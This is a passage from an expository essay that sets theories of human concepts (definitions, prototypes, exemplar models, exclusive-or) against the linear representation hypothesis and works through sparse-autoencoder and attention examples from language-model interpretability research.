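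Zhang and colleagues relaxed the definition for a real language model. They took 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), sorted by their opening letters. They represented each letter or prefix by the most selective latent that was active on 70% of its tokens, so the latent no longer had to be a necessary condition. Even so, the latent matched its letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to track a B somewhere near the start. "Begins with B" is a very clear classical concept, so this result is evidence against the idea that latents supply definitions. The result is about SAEs, however, and Chanin and colleagues found that simple probes on the model's own activation vectors identified first letters better than any SAE latent did.

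The latents also rarely preserved the human hierarchy. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", but of 58,104 such pairs, only 0.8% were strictly nested among the latents. In 39% of the pairs, parent and child had the same latent.

These data also complicate the explanation of absorption. In the artificial example, a child absorbs its parent. In Gemma, 99.99% of the absorbing latents were not children of the latent they took over from, and about half of the tokens they responded to did not begin with the letter. One SAE's S latent missed 682 tokens that begin with S, and a latent for the fragment "st", which also responds to "estanding", absorbed 306 of them. Sparsity may still cause absorption, but the categories involved overlap without either containing the other.

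The latents do preserve some of the human hierarchy of concepts. Zhang and colleagues paired latents with the narrowest other latent that covered most of the same tokens. Where the covering latent was fairly specific, 70% of the pairs were a kind and its subkind, such as news media and Reuters. But for 87% of the covered latents, the covering latent was very broad, and the latent for "time" often did not cover the latents for days of the week.

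## Prototypes and typicality: concepts as weighted sums

Prototype theorists keep the list of attributes but drop the requirement that every member have all of them. They started from the observation that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. When Rosch asked 200 American students in 1975 how well various things fitted the category of furniture, chairs and sofas came first, a lamp came 31st and a telephone came 60th. People largely agree on such typicality ratings. They also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm it of a less typical bird, and they name typical members more often when asked to list examples of a category. The classical theory doesn't predict these differences, because everything that fits a definition fits it equally well.

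### Counting shared attributes

Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that a typical member of a category shares many attributes with other members and few with members of other categories. To test this, they chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 items in each, from very good examples to very poor ones. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item, so that 20 students described every item. Two judges deleted obviously false attributes and, when an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another, credited it to both. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's *family-resemblance score* was the sum of the weights of its attributes.

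Suppose that robins, sparrows, crows, ducks and penguins are the only birds. All five have feathers (weight 5), all but the penguin fly (4), robins, sparrows and crows live in trees (3), robins and sparrows sing (2), and ducks and penguins swim (2). A robin's score is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14, and a penguin's is 5 + 2 = 7. A robin also shares four attributes with itself, four with a sparrow, three with a crow, two with a duck and one with a penguin, which again makes 14. The score therefore measures an item's total overlap with the members of the category.

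Overlap within the category isn't enough to tell birds from other animals, though, because a bat flies and lives in trees, so it also scores 7. Attributes that are common outside the category should count for less, so we can weight each attribute by its *cue validity*, which is the number of category members with the attribute divided by the number of all relevant items with it. Suppose the only other animals are bats, squirrels, otters and seals. Feathers and singing each have a cue validity of 1, because only birds have them. Flying has 4/5 because the bat also flies, living in trees has 3/5 because the bat and the squirrel also live there, and swimming has 2/4 because the otter and the seal also swim. If we add up each animal's cue validities, the bat scores just below the penguin.

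| Animal | Attributes | Family-resemblance score | Total cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, sparrow | feathers, flies, trees, sings | 14 | 3.4 |
| crow | feathers, flies, trees | 12 | 2.4 |
| duck | feathers, flies, swims | 11 | 2.3 |
| penguin | feathers, swims | 7 | 1.5 |
| bat | flies, trees | 7 | 1.4 |

In the real data, the ranking of items by family-resemblance score was close to their ranking by typicality. Rosch and Mervis measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, and hardly changed when they replaced each weight with its logarithm.

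Four of the six categories had only one attribute that belonged to all 20 items, and the other two had none. For fruit it was "you eat it", which doesn't distinguish fruit from other food. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that definitions seem plausible because people think of a category's most typical members, such as cars and buses for "vehicle", and these do have many attributes in common.

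Rosch and Mervis also taught students artificial categories of letter strings, because nobody can change the attributes in natural categories to see what happens to typicality. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string scrambled. If each letter is an attribute, the scores are 15, 19, 21, 21, 19 and 15, and no letter occurs in all six strings. Students made about half as many errors on the high-scoring strings as on the low-scoring ones (2.8 against 5.5), recognised them faster after practice (560 against 692 milliseconds) and ranked them as better examples. These differences disappeared in a control category where every string scored 12.

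Overlap with another category had the opposite effect. When students learned the control strings alongside a category that used some of the same letters, they made 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most. Each condition had only ten students, but each student saw a different set of letters, so the effect is unlikely to come from the letters themselves. In pictures of real objects, too, more typical cars shared fewer attributes with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a rank correlation of −0.86).

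### The same sum in a network

Adding a threshold turns the score into a model of classification. An item with attributes a₁ to aₙ belongs to the category if

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ ≥ t

With cue validities as the weights w and a threshold t of 1.45, the model accepts all five birds and rejects the bat. A definition is the special case in which every weight is 1 and the threshold is n.

Rosch and Mervis meant their scores to describe how categories are structured, not what happens in people's heads, and Rosch wrote elsewhere that her principles were not a model of how adults categorise things. Other psychologists did propose such models, including one in which people assign an item to the category with the most similar prototype. If similarity means closeness in a space, this rule also uses a weighted sum. An item x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if |x − q|² − |x − p|² is positive.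 The |x|² terms cancel and leave 2(p − q)·x plus a constant, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

A linear readout of a network has the same form. Let r be a set of weights for the entries of an activation vector x. If the LRH formula holds, then

r·x = r·b + f₁(r·d₁) + f₂(r·d₂) + … + fₘ(r·dₘ)

A weighted sum of the vector's entries is therefore also a weighted sum of the feature strengths (plus a constant), in which feature i has weight r·dᵢ. To apply the bird model, a network with a feature for each of the five attributes needs an r that gives each feature the right weight. Such an r exists as long as none of the five directions is a linear combination of the others. In superposition, other features also get small weights and disturb the result, which is the interference described earlier.

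A unit like the one for "bachelor" can apply the threshold by subtracting 1.45. Its output would be 1.95 for a robin, 0.95 for a crow, 0.85 for a duck, 0.05 for a penguin and 0 for a bat. A single unit could both separate birds from bats and rank the birds by typicality.

The prototype account is therefore the closest of the four accounts of concepts to the LRH. Both use weighted sums in which no particular term is required. With a threshold, either sum can distinguish categories only if they are linearly separable. But the prototype account is about which things fall under a concept, while the LRH is about what an activation vector is made of. On the composition view, the features active at the word "robin" correspond to the attributes. On the one-direction view, "bird" is a single feature, and an earlier layer could have computed its strength from a weighted list, a definition or stored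 examples.

### Odd numbers and bookends

Critics of prototype theory accept the ratings but dispute what follows from them. The argument they object to runs as follows:

1. People rate some members of a category as better examples than others.
2. If a category produces graded ratings, it has a family-resemblance structure, and membership in it is a matter of degree.
3. Categories such as fruit therefore have no definition.

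Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, challenged step 2 by repeating Rosch's experiments with categories that do have definitions. People gave graded ratings for odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures, just as they did for sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. In a second experiment, people confirmed membership faster for typical members in both kinds of category. In a third, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that being an odd number is not, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Adults also call 400 a better even number than 798.

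No odd number is odder than another, so these ratings can't be measuring degrees of membership. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, concluded more generally that prototype structure implies nothing about whether people think of membership as graded. To explain their results, Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to it and a separate procedure for identifying members. The core of "grandmother" might be "mother of a parent", while the procedure might use grey hair as a cue. Typicality would come from the procedure. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues argued that attribute lists are too impoverished to describe mental categories in general.

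The objection defeats step 2, but it doesn't refute the weighted sum. In the model above, a penguin scores less than half as much as a robin, but both pass the threshold, so both count fully as birds. Odd numbers are harder to account for. The model can explain why 3 seems a better example than 447 only if some of its attributes are unrelated to being odd, such as being small or familiar.

Many everyday categories have unclear boundaries. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but on intermediate items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. According to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*,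 students changed their minds 22% of the time on intermediate items, but less than 3% of the time on the best examples and clear non-members.

This is a problem for definitions and for a weighted sum with fixed weights and a fixed threshold, which would give the same answer every time. A prototype theorist can reply that the score or the threshold varies slightly between occasions, so answers will change mostly for items near the threshold. If a student says yes with probability p in each session, independently, the chance of a changed answer is 2p(1 − p). A rate of 22% corresponds to a p of about 0.87 or 0.13. By this rough calculation, students usually leaned clearly one way even on intermediate items, so some of the disagreement among them may reflect stable differences in their weights or thresholds.

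Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested the prototype account on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. If similarity to a prototype determines both typicality and membership, the share of people who say an item belongs to the category should rise steadily with its typicality. It largely did, along a clear threshold curve, but there were systematic exceptions. Hampton attributed these partly to typicality ratings also reflecting unfamiliarity or associations irrelevant to the category. Familiarity could also explain why people rate some odd numbers as more typical than others. This explanation keeps the weighted sum, but it means that typicality ratings are an imperfect measure of it.

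Neither objection challenges a premise of the LRH, on the composition view or the one-direction view. The hypothesis does not depend on inferences from human ratings, and its formula has no threshold. SAEs do have thresholds: a latent is either on or off, and a small change in the text can switch a latent near its cut-off. Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a useful warning for interpretability researchers, because a "bird" feature may be stronger at "robin" than at "penguin" even though the network treats both fully as birds.

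### What the strength of a feature measures

Suppose a network's "bird" feature has a strength of 0.9 on one text and 0.3 on another. The difference could reflect typicality (how good an example of a bird the text describes), confidence (how strongly the text suggests that there is a bird at all), or prominence (how much of the text is about the bird), and these can vary separately.

| Sentence | Typical bird? | Clearly a bird? | Mainly about the bird? |
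|---|---|---|---|
| The robin sang from its nest all morning. | yes | yes | yes |
| The penguin slid across the ice to its chick. | no | yes | yes |
| The small shape in the hedge may have been a robin. | yes | no | yes |
| She signed the lease while a robin sang outside. | yes | yes | no |

A feature that tracks typicality should be weaker on the penguin sentence than on the first sentence. Likewise, a feature that tracks confidence should be weaker on the hedge sentence, and one that tracks prominence should be weaker on the lease sentence. For other properties, a feature's strength might measure intensity. For example, a furious letter is angrier than an annoyed one, although both are clearly angry.

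The LRH is compatible with all of these. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) takes a version from the SAE literature in which the only condition on a feature's strength is that it can't be negative. The formula doesn't specify what must change in the text for that strength to double. Training an SAE doesn't determine this either, because it adjusts the strengths to rebuild vectors accurately from few latents. Strength may reflect different things for different features, and one strength may combine several influences.

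Typicality data can therefore refute the LRH only in combination with an assumption about where typicality should appear. It might appear as strength along the category's own direction, but under the conditions of Park and colleagues' theorem, every animal word has the same value along the "animal" vector. Typicality would then have to appear in some other way, such as in which other features are active. That would be closer to Rosch and Mervis's explanation, in which a robin is typical because of the attributes it shares with other birds.

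### Typicality inside language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models of up to 72 billion parameters with classic human data. They digitised the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, together covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each word, they took the model's stored vector, which is the same in every context, and the vectors from each layer when the word appeared in a sentence such as "This is a robin."

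They tested category boundaries by using the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched those categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Agreement at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so size alone did not determine agreement.

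The figures for stored vectors are less reliable. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45, but their breakdown by data set gives values between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.1 for the Llama models. Bolik and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different clustering method and got between 0.06 and 0.12 for the stored vectors of eight models. At the best layers of the same models they got between 0.30 and 0.49, which supports the main finding that models recover human categories fairly well.

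For most models, however, the rank correlation between vector similarity and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (Captions to their detailed results instead describe a comparison with the centre of a cluster, which would be closer to a prototype.) Rosch and Mervis's attribute counts had matched typicality ratings far more closely, although people had supplied those attributes.

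The most important evidence against a general failure comes from the stored vectors in the same study, where the correlations were 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec, and 0.28 to 0.53 for the text part of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Word2vec learns only from ordinary text, so such text must contain some information about typicality, and a lack of it in the training data can't fully explain the weak results for larger models. The correlations for BERT-large and CLIP fell to about 0.15 or less at the deeper layers that separated the categories best.

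Shani and colleagues think that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. They scored each grouping of the items by adding the information a group carries about which item is in it to the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But k-means forms clusters by reducing these same squared distances, so its clusters have a built-in advantage when they are scored on the vectors used to form them. The explanation of the typicality result depends on this comparison, although the result itself doesn't.

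Using cosine similarity also limits what the typicality result means for the LRH. The cosine between "robin" and "bird" is a weighted sum of the entries of the "robin" vector, divided by the lengths of both vectors. The weights are the entries of the "bird" vector, which reflect everything the model encodes about the word "bird", including that it is a common English noun. The low correlations are evidence that these particular weights don't capture typicality well, but other weights might recover it from the same vector. Researchers could check by fitting a probe to the human ratings for some categories and testing it on the rest.

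Researchers use SAE latents because people can often interpret them, so Bolik and colleagues asked whether SAEs would come closer to human judgements. They replaced cosine similarity with overlap, the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for either. If "robin" activates five latents, "bird" activates four, and they share three, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

In their main test, on Google's Gemma 3 270M with an SAE of about 16,000 latents, the rank correlations with human typicality were close to zero for most categories. The active sets did not improve the boundaries either. Their best agreement was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the model's activation vectors. The active sets did slightly better than the activation vectors on some larger Gemma models and clearly worse on Llama 3.1 8B. The overlaps correlated with the model's cosine similarities at the same layer,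 so they weren't just noise.

Some categories had correlations far from zero, but these are weak evidence on their own. One of the three data sets averages only six items per category, and with six items a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.45 even if the two orders are unrelated. The lack of any consistent pattern across categories, layers and models is more informative.

The main model's small size probably doesn't explain the result, since Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same result in models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Llama and Mistral. Larger closed models could still differ, but neither team could test them because the method requires access to a model's internal state.

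The prompt is a more serious limitation. These models read from left to right, so when they process "robin" in "This is a robin.", nothing in the preceding text indicates that the relevant category is birds. People who rate typicality know which category they are judging, and a network may compute typicality only when the text calls for it. Shani and colleagues tried eight wordings, including "A typical robin would be", but reported the comparison only for clusters. None of the eight mentioned an item together with its category.

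Using only active sets also leaves out activation strength, one of the most likely places to find typicality. The invented bird unit had an output of 1.95 for a robin and 0.05 for a penguin, but both count as "on" in an active set. Bolik and colleagues' experiment therefore can't show whether strength measures typicality. An overlap measure that gives more weight to stronger latents could test this on the same data.

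Bolik and colleagues also compared each item with the name of its category, whereas Rosch and Mervis compared it with the category's other members. "Robin" and "bird" might have few active latents in common even if "robin" has many in common with "sparrow" and "crow". The family-resemblance score is the sum of an item's overlaps with all the members, so researchers could compute it directly from active sets. Bolik and colleagues measured overlaps between members, but used them only to form clusters. Ranking the members of each category by their total overlap would match the 1975 experiment much more closely.

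## Exemplars and the limits of weighted sums

A weighted sum treats each attribute separately, so flying adds the same amount to an animal's bird score whether or not the animal has feathers. In exemplar models, which compare a new case with remembered ones, a match on one attribute counts for more when the other attributes match too. These models can learn categories that no weighted list of attributes can describe. Since the LRH also relies on sums, the same limit might apply to networks.

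### Similarity as a product

Most later work builds on the *context model*, which Medin and Schaffer introduced in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). It compares a new item with every stored item, one attribute at a time. A match counts as 1, and a mismatch on attribute k counts as a number sₖ between 0 and 1. Multiplying these numbers gives the similarity of two items, so

similarity(x, y) = the product of sₖ over all attributes k on which x and y differ

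Let S(A) be an item's total similarity to the stored members of category A, and S(B) its total similarity to those of B. The probability that someone puts the item in A is then

P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

Because similarities are multiplied, one close match counts for more than several loose ones. Suppose every s is 0.3. An item that differs from one stored item in one attribute and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. An item that differs from both in two attributes has a total of only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although there are four mismatches in each case. A single mismatch can also be decisive. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but isn't alive. If the s for being alive is close to 0, the other resemblances hardly matter. The model can therefore treat an attribute as practically necessary without containing a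 definition.

Robert Nosofsky extended the model to attributes that vary continuously, such as size. His *generalized context model* first computes a distance between two items and then turns it into a similarity:

d(x, y) = c(w₁|x₁ − y₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|)

similarity(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y))

The weights w add up to 1 and represent how much attention a person pays to each attribute, while c represents how sharply the person distinguishes items overall. If every attribute is 0 or 1, a mismatch on attribute k multiplies the similarity by e^(−cwₖ), so the original model is a special case with sₖ = e^(−cwₖ).

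*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses the same summed similarity to model how typical an item seems and whether people think they have seen it before. Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score is a similar sum, but it counts the attributes that two members share instead of multiplying.

### Nine cards in two categories

Medin and Schaffer's best-known design uses nine cards that vary in colour, shape, size and number of figures. Each attribute has two values, written as 1 and 0. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most common values in A give the prototype 1111. The prototype of B is 0000, although the cards in B are evenly split on shape, the second attribute.

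The critical cards are 1110 and 1010, which differ only in shape. Card 1110 shares three attributes with A's prototype, and card 1010 shares two. Since 1 is the more typical shape for A, a weighted sum can't score 1110 lower than 1010, and the two tie only if shape has no weight.

The context model instead ranks 1010 above 1110. If every s is 0.3, the card 1110 has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.3 to 1010, and 0.09 to each of the other three members of A, for a total of 1.57. But it also differs in only one attribute from two members of B, 1100 and 0110. Its total similarity to B is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.0081 + 0.027 = 0.635, so P(A) is 1.57/2.205, or 0.71. The card 1010 differs in only one attribute from two other members of A, and no member of B is that close. Its total similarity is 1.654 to A and 0.297 to B, so P(A) is 0.85.

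In one experiment, 32 people sorted the nine cards up to 16 times, learning after each answer whether they were right. The last column shows how many errors they made on each card.

| Card | Category | Attributes shared with own prototype | Context model's probability of a correct answer | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 3 | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| 1010 | A | 2 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| 1011 | A | 3 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
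| 1101 | A | 3 | 0.74 | 4.8 |
| 0111 | A | 3 | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.62 | 5.5 |
| 0110 | B | 2 | 0.62 | 5.2 |
| 0001 | B | 3 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| 0000 | B | 4 | 0.88 | 3.1 |

People found 1010 easier than 1110, as the context model predicts. With a single value of 0.3 for every attribute, the model also predicts the order of the other cards almost exactly. When Medin and Schaffer fitted a separate value to each attribute, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the best weighted sum.

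The result was weaker on other measures and with other materials. On a test after training, people put 1010 in the right category more often than 1110 (88% against 78%), but their ratings for the two cards did not differ significantly. With drawings of faces instead of shapes, only 14 of 32 people learned the categories, and the difference in errors was reliable only among those 14, who all responded faster to 1010 than to 1110.

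The context model also explains why people often classify a category's prototype very well even if they have never seen it, a finding that had seemed to require stored prototypes. A's prototype, 1111, was not shown in training, but it differs in only one attribute from four of A's five members. The model therefore puts it in A with probability 0.86, higher than for the trained card 1110. People put it in A 94% of the time. A memory of only individual cases can therefore produce behaviour that seems to depend on a stored average.

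### Thirty data sets and a dispute

A weighted sum can sort these nine cards perfectly because, if shape is ignored, every member of A has at least two 1s and every member of B has at most one. The experiment therefore concerns how people learn, and its main critics argued that it encouraged them to memorise.

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, pointed out that most experiments favouring exemplars used about four items per category, repeated them many times, and used categories whose items had little in common. The nine cards fit this description. On average, two members of A share 2 of their 4 attributes, while a member of A and a member of B share 1.65. Learning such cards one by one may be easier than looking for what unites a category.

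Smith and Minda also objected that researchers usually analysed only the end of training, when people had seen each item many times. They followed learners throughout training on made-up six-letter words, with seven words per category. Words in the same category shared 3.88 letters on average, and words in different categories shared 2.12. With these larger and better separated categories, a prototype model described people's choices better than an exemplar model early in training, and its advantage faded slowly. With small and poorly separated categories, the exemplar model was better from the start.

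Two years later, in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 data sets that used the nine-card structure. They found no overall advantage of 1010 over 1110. They also found that exemplar models fitted better than prototype models only because they gave trained items an advantage over new ones. Prototype models fitted equally well once they could do the same.

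Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, replied that many of the 30 data sets came from experiments that had changed the design so much that they no longer tested the original structure. He also found it implausible that people remember an exemplar either completely or not at all, as Smith and Minda's extended prototype models assume. In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen used simulations to argue that one exemplar system can reproduce many findings that others had explained with separate systems for rules and prototypes. The dispute has continued, and *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat* (Hu and Nosofsky, 2022) defends the exemplar model in a setting where people see each training item only once. Other researchers had presented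 this setting as a severe challenge to the model.

A flexible exemplar model can reproduce the predictions of a prototype model, and a prototype model with added memory for trained items can reproduce those of an exemplar model, so a good fit to one small experiment is weak evidence for either. It matters more for the LRH whether people can learn categories that no weighted sum of the attributes could describe.

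### Exclusive-or

The simplest such category is *exclusive-or*, which contains the items that have exactly one of two attributes. If the attributes are red (rather than blue) and triangular (rather than square), the members are red squares and blue triangles. With 1 for an attribute that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the members are 10 and 01, and the non-members are 00 and 11. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, the members score w₁ and w₂. Both scores must be at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be at least 2t. The non-members score 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both scores must be below t, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂, must be less than 2t. These requirements contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

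In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of how hard such categories are to learn. They took the eight possible combinations of three two-valued attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and divided them into two groups of four. Apart from relabelling, there are only six ways to do this:

- In Type I, one attribute decides the category.
- Type II is exclusive-or on two attributes, and the third is irrelevant.
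- Types III, IV and V can each be described as a simple rule with exceptions. In Type IV, an item belongs if it has at least two of three typical values, as in a family resemblance.
- In Type VI, changing any one attribute changes the category, so learners have to memorise all eight items.

Only Types I and IV are linearly separable. If people relied on weighted sums, Type IV should be easier than Type II. But Shepard and colleagues found that Type I was easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, and finally Type VI. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated part of the study with a richer set of measurements and found the same order.

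Stored exemplars alone don't explain this order either. With every s at 0.3, the context model gives an average probability of a correct answer of 0.72 for Type IV and only 0.64 for Type II. But people learning Type II can ignore the third attribute. In the generalized context model, the attention this frees up goes to the other two attributes, which lowers their s from 0.3 to 0.16 and raises the average for Type II to 0.76, above Type IV. Type IV gains nothing from such a shift, since all three attributes are relevant.

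In 1981, Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel compared linearly separable and inseparable categories more directly in several experiments, and found no general advantage for the separable ones. Smith and Minda's criticism applies here too, because the categories were small enough to memorise. The experiments show that people can learn inseparable categories and don't always find them harder, but leave open whether people prefer separable ones when categories are large.

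The resulting objection to feature lists has three steps:

1. A weighted sum of attributes with a threshold can describe only linearly separable categories.
2. People learn some inseparable categories, and some of these are easier than separable ones.
3. At least some human categories are therefore not weighted sums of the attributes that describe their members.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on a fixed list of attributes that includes "red" and "triangle" and excludes "red triangle".

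### Adding a third feature

A linear readout is a weighted sum of feature strengths, so a network whose vectors contain only a feature f₁ for "red" and a feature f₂ for "triangle" has the same problem as the attribute list. The problem disappears if the vectors also contain the product f₁f₂, which is 1 only when both features are present.

| f₁ | f₂ | f₁f₂ | f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
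| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, exclusive-or, is a weighted sum of the first three with weights 1, 1 and −2. Computing the product f₁f₂ takes one nonlinear step. A network can do this with a single unit that adds f₁ and f₂, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The LRH allows such steps between layers. The product is then one more term in the sum on the composition view, and the category itself can have a direction on the one-direction view.

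Exemplar models use the same solution on a larger scale. *A Tutorial on Kernel Methods for Categorization* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2007) explains that these models are closely related to *kernel methods*, a family of machine-learning techniques. A *kernel* measures the similarity between two items. Its value equals the result of replacing each item with a longer list of numbers, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The method never has to write out the longer lists, because the kernel can be computed directly from the original items.

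The context model's longer list is easy to find. Write each attribute as u = 1 or u = −1. With s = 0.3, the factor that one attribute contributes to the similarity of items u and v is 0.65 + 0.35uv, which is 1 for a match and 0.3 for a mismatch. For two attributes, multiplying the factors gives

similarity = 0.42 + 0.23u₁v₁ + 0.23u₂v₂ + 0.12(u₁u₂)(v₁v₂)

This is a weighted sum over the entries of the list (1, u₁, u₂, u₁u₂), so the exemplar model already includes the product of the attributes. Adding the similarities to all members of A and subtracting those to all members of B still gives a weighted sum of these four entries. For exclusive-or, every term except the last cancels, leaving S(A) − S(B) = −0.49u₁u₂. The item 10 has u₁u₂ = −1, so the difference is 0.49 in favour of A.

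With n attributes, the longer list has 2ⁿ entries, one for the product of each subset of attributes, which gives 16 entries for Medin and Schaffer's cards. If the attributes vary continuously, the list can be infinitely long. In both cases, a single threshold on a weighted sum of these entries separates A from B. In this sense, an exemplar model is a prototype model with a much longer list of attributes.

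This may help explain why the two accounts compare differently outside the laboratory. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) reports that exemplar models do better on artificial categories with complex boundaries, but that this advantage disappeared in a study of natural images based on more than 500,000 human decisions. That study took its descriptions of the images from deep networks. The last step of such a network is usually a linear readout, so training pushes the categories towards linear separability. A prototype model that uses the network's descriptions may therefore be at little disadvantage.

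### What the rescue costs

The objection from exclusive-or therefore doesn't refute the LRH, but answering it with product features requires many more features. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Superposition makes room for many directions, but products also increase the number of features present at once, which is harder to accommodate. If 100 features are present, so are their 4,950 pairwise products.

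For a million features with 100 present at once, the formula k² log m gave about 138,000 dimensions for linear reading, leaving out constant factors. Adding all pairwise products raises k to 5,050 and m to about 500 billion, and the formula then gives about 690 million dimensions. Some special arrangement might need fewer, because products never occur without their parts. But real models have only a few thousand dimensions, so a network can probably make only a small fraction of its possible products readable, and training has to select the useful ones.

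The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Any yes-or-no category defined on n yes-or-no attributes, including Type VI and arbitrary lists, is a weighted sum of the attributes' 2ⁿ products. If researchers may add whatever features they need after seeing the category, every such category is linear in some set of features. The hypothesis is informative only if they say in advance which features the network has, or limit their number.

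Exemplar models have a similar problem if each stored item gets its own adjustable weight. Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.99 but belong to opposite categories, which the model should score as 1 and −1. Weights of 100 and −100 give these scores, since 100 − 99 = 1 and 99 − 100 = −1. The model fits both items, but only because the large weights override the similarity it is meant to rely on. The usual remedy is *regularization*, a penalty for large weights that accepts some errors on known items in return for better predictions about new ones.

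For the same reason, a successful probe for exclusive-or is weak evidence that the network has a feature for that category. Suppose a unit computes f₁ + f₂ − 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 0 for 00, 0.5 for 10 and 01, and 1.5 for 11. The unit isn't specific to exclusive-or, but a probe can still compute exclusive-or by subtracting four times the unit's output from 3(f₁ + f₂), which gives 1 for 10 and 01 and 0 for 00 and 11. A layer with thousands of miscellaneous units will make many such categories readable by accident.

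### One latent for every example

SAEs can also turn into exemplar models. Suppose the activation vectors in a training set are all different and have the same length, and an SAE has one latent for each. Each latent points along its own vector, and its cut-off is so high that no other vector in the set can activate it. This SAE rebuilds every training vector exactly with one active latent. No SAE could do better on accuracy and sparsity together, but its latents don't represent anything the vectors have in common. It is an exemplar model with an extremely strict threshold for similarity, so a new vector usually activates no latent and the SAE outputs only the constant b.

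Real SAEs are far from this limit because they train on many more vectors than they have latents, and researchers can measure how well the SAEs rebuild vectors from new text. But many intermediate cases are possible. A latent might respond to a small cluster of nearly identical passages, such as a licence notice that appears on thousands of web pages. Psychologists also have intermediate models, such as SUSTAIN, which Bennett and Gobet describe. It represents a category by a few clusters and adds a new one only when an item is unexpected, for example because the model's prediction was wrong.

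This is another reason a larger catalogue of latents doesn't necessarily describe a network's features better. One way to tell a feature from a stored cluster is to look at combinations absent from the training data. A latent for "is in French" should activate on a French text about an unfamiliar subject, while a latent for a cluster of French recipes probably won't.

### Attention as retrieval

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a mechanism that closely resembles the context model. An *attention head* brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a *query* q from the vector at the current position, and a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ from the vector at each position i. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

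output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each weight aᵢ is proportional to e^(q·kᵢ), ignoring a constant that scales the dot product. Since q·kᵢ is a sum over dimensions, its exponential is a product with one factor per dimension, just as similarity in the context model is a product with one factor per attribute. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1 and plays the same role as dividing by S(A) + S(B).

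A single head could even reproduce the results for the nine cards. Put the cards and their categories in the text, and let the keys list the cards' attributes as 1 and −1. Let the query do the same for the card in question, with every entry multiplied by 0.6. Each mismatch then lowers q·kᵢ by 1.2 and multiplies the weight by e^(−1.2), which is about 0.3. If the values are a direction d_A for cards in A and d_B for cards in B, the head's output for 1110 is

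0.71d_A + 0.29d_B

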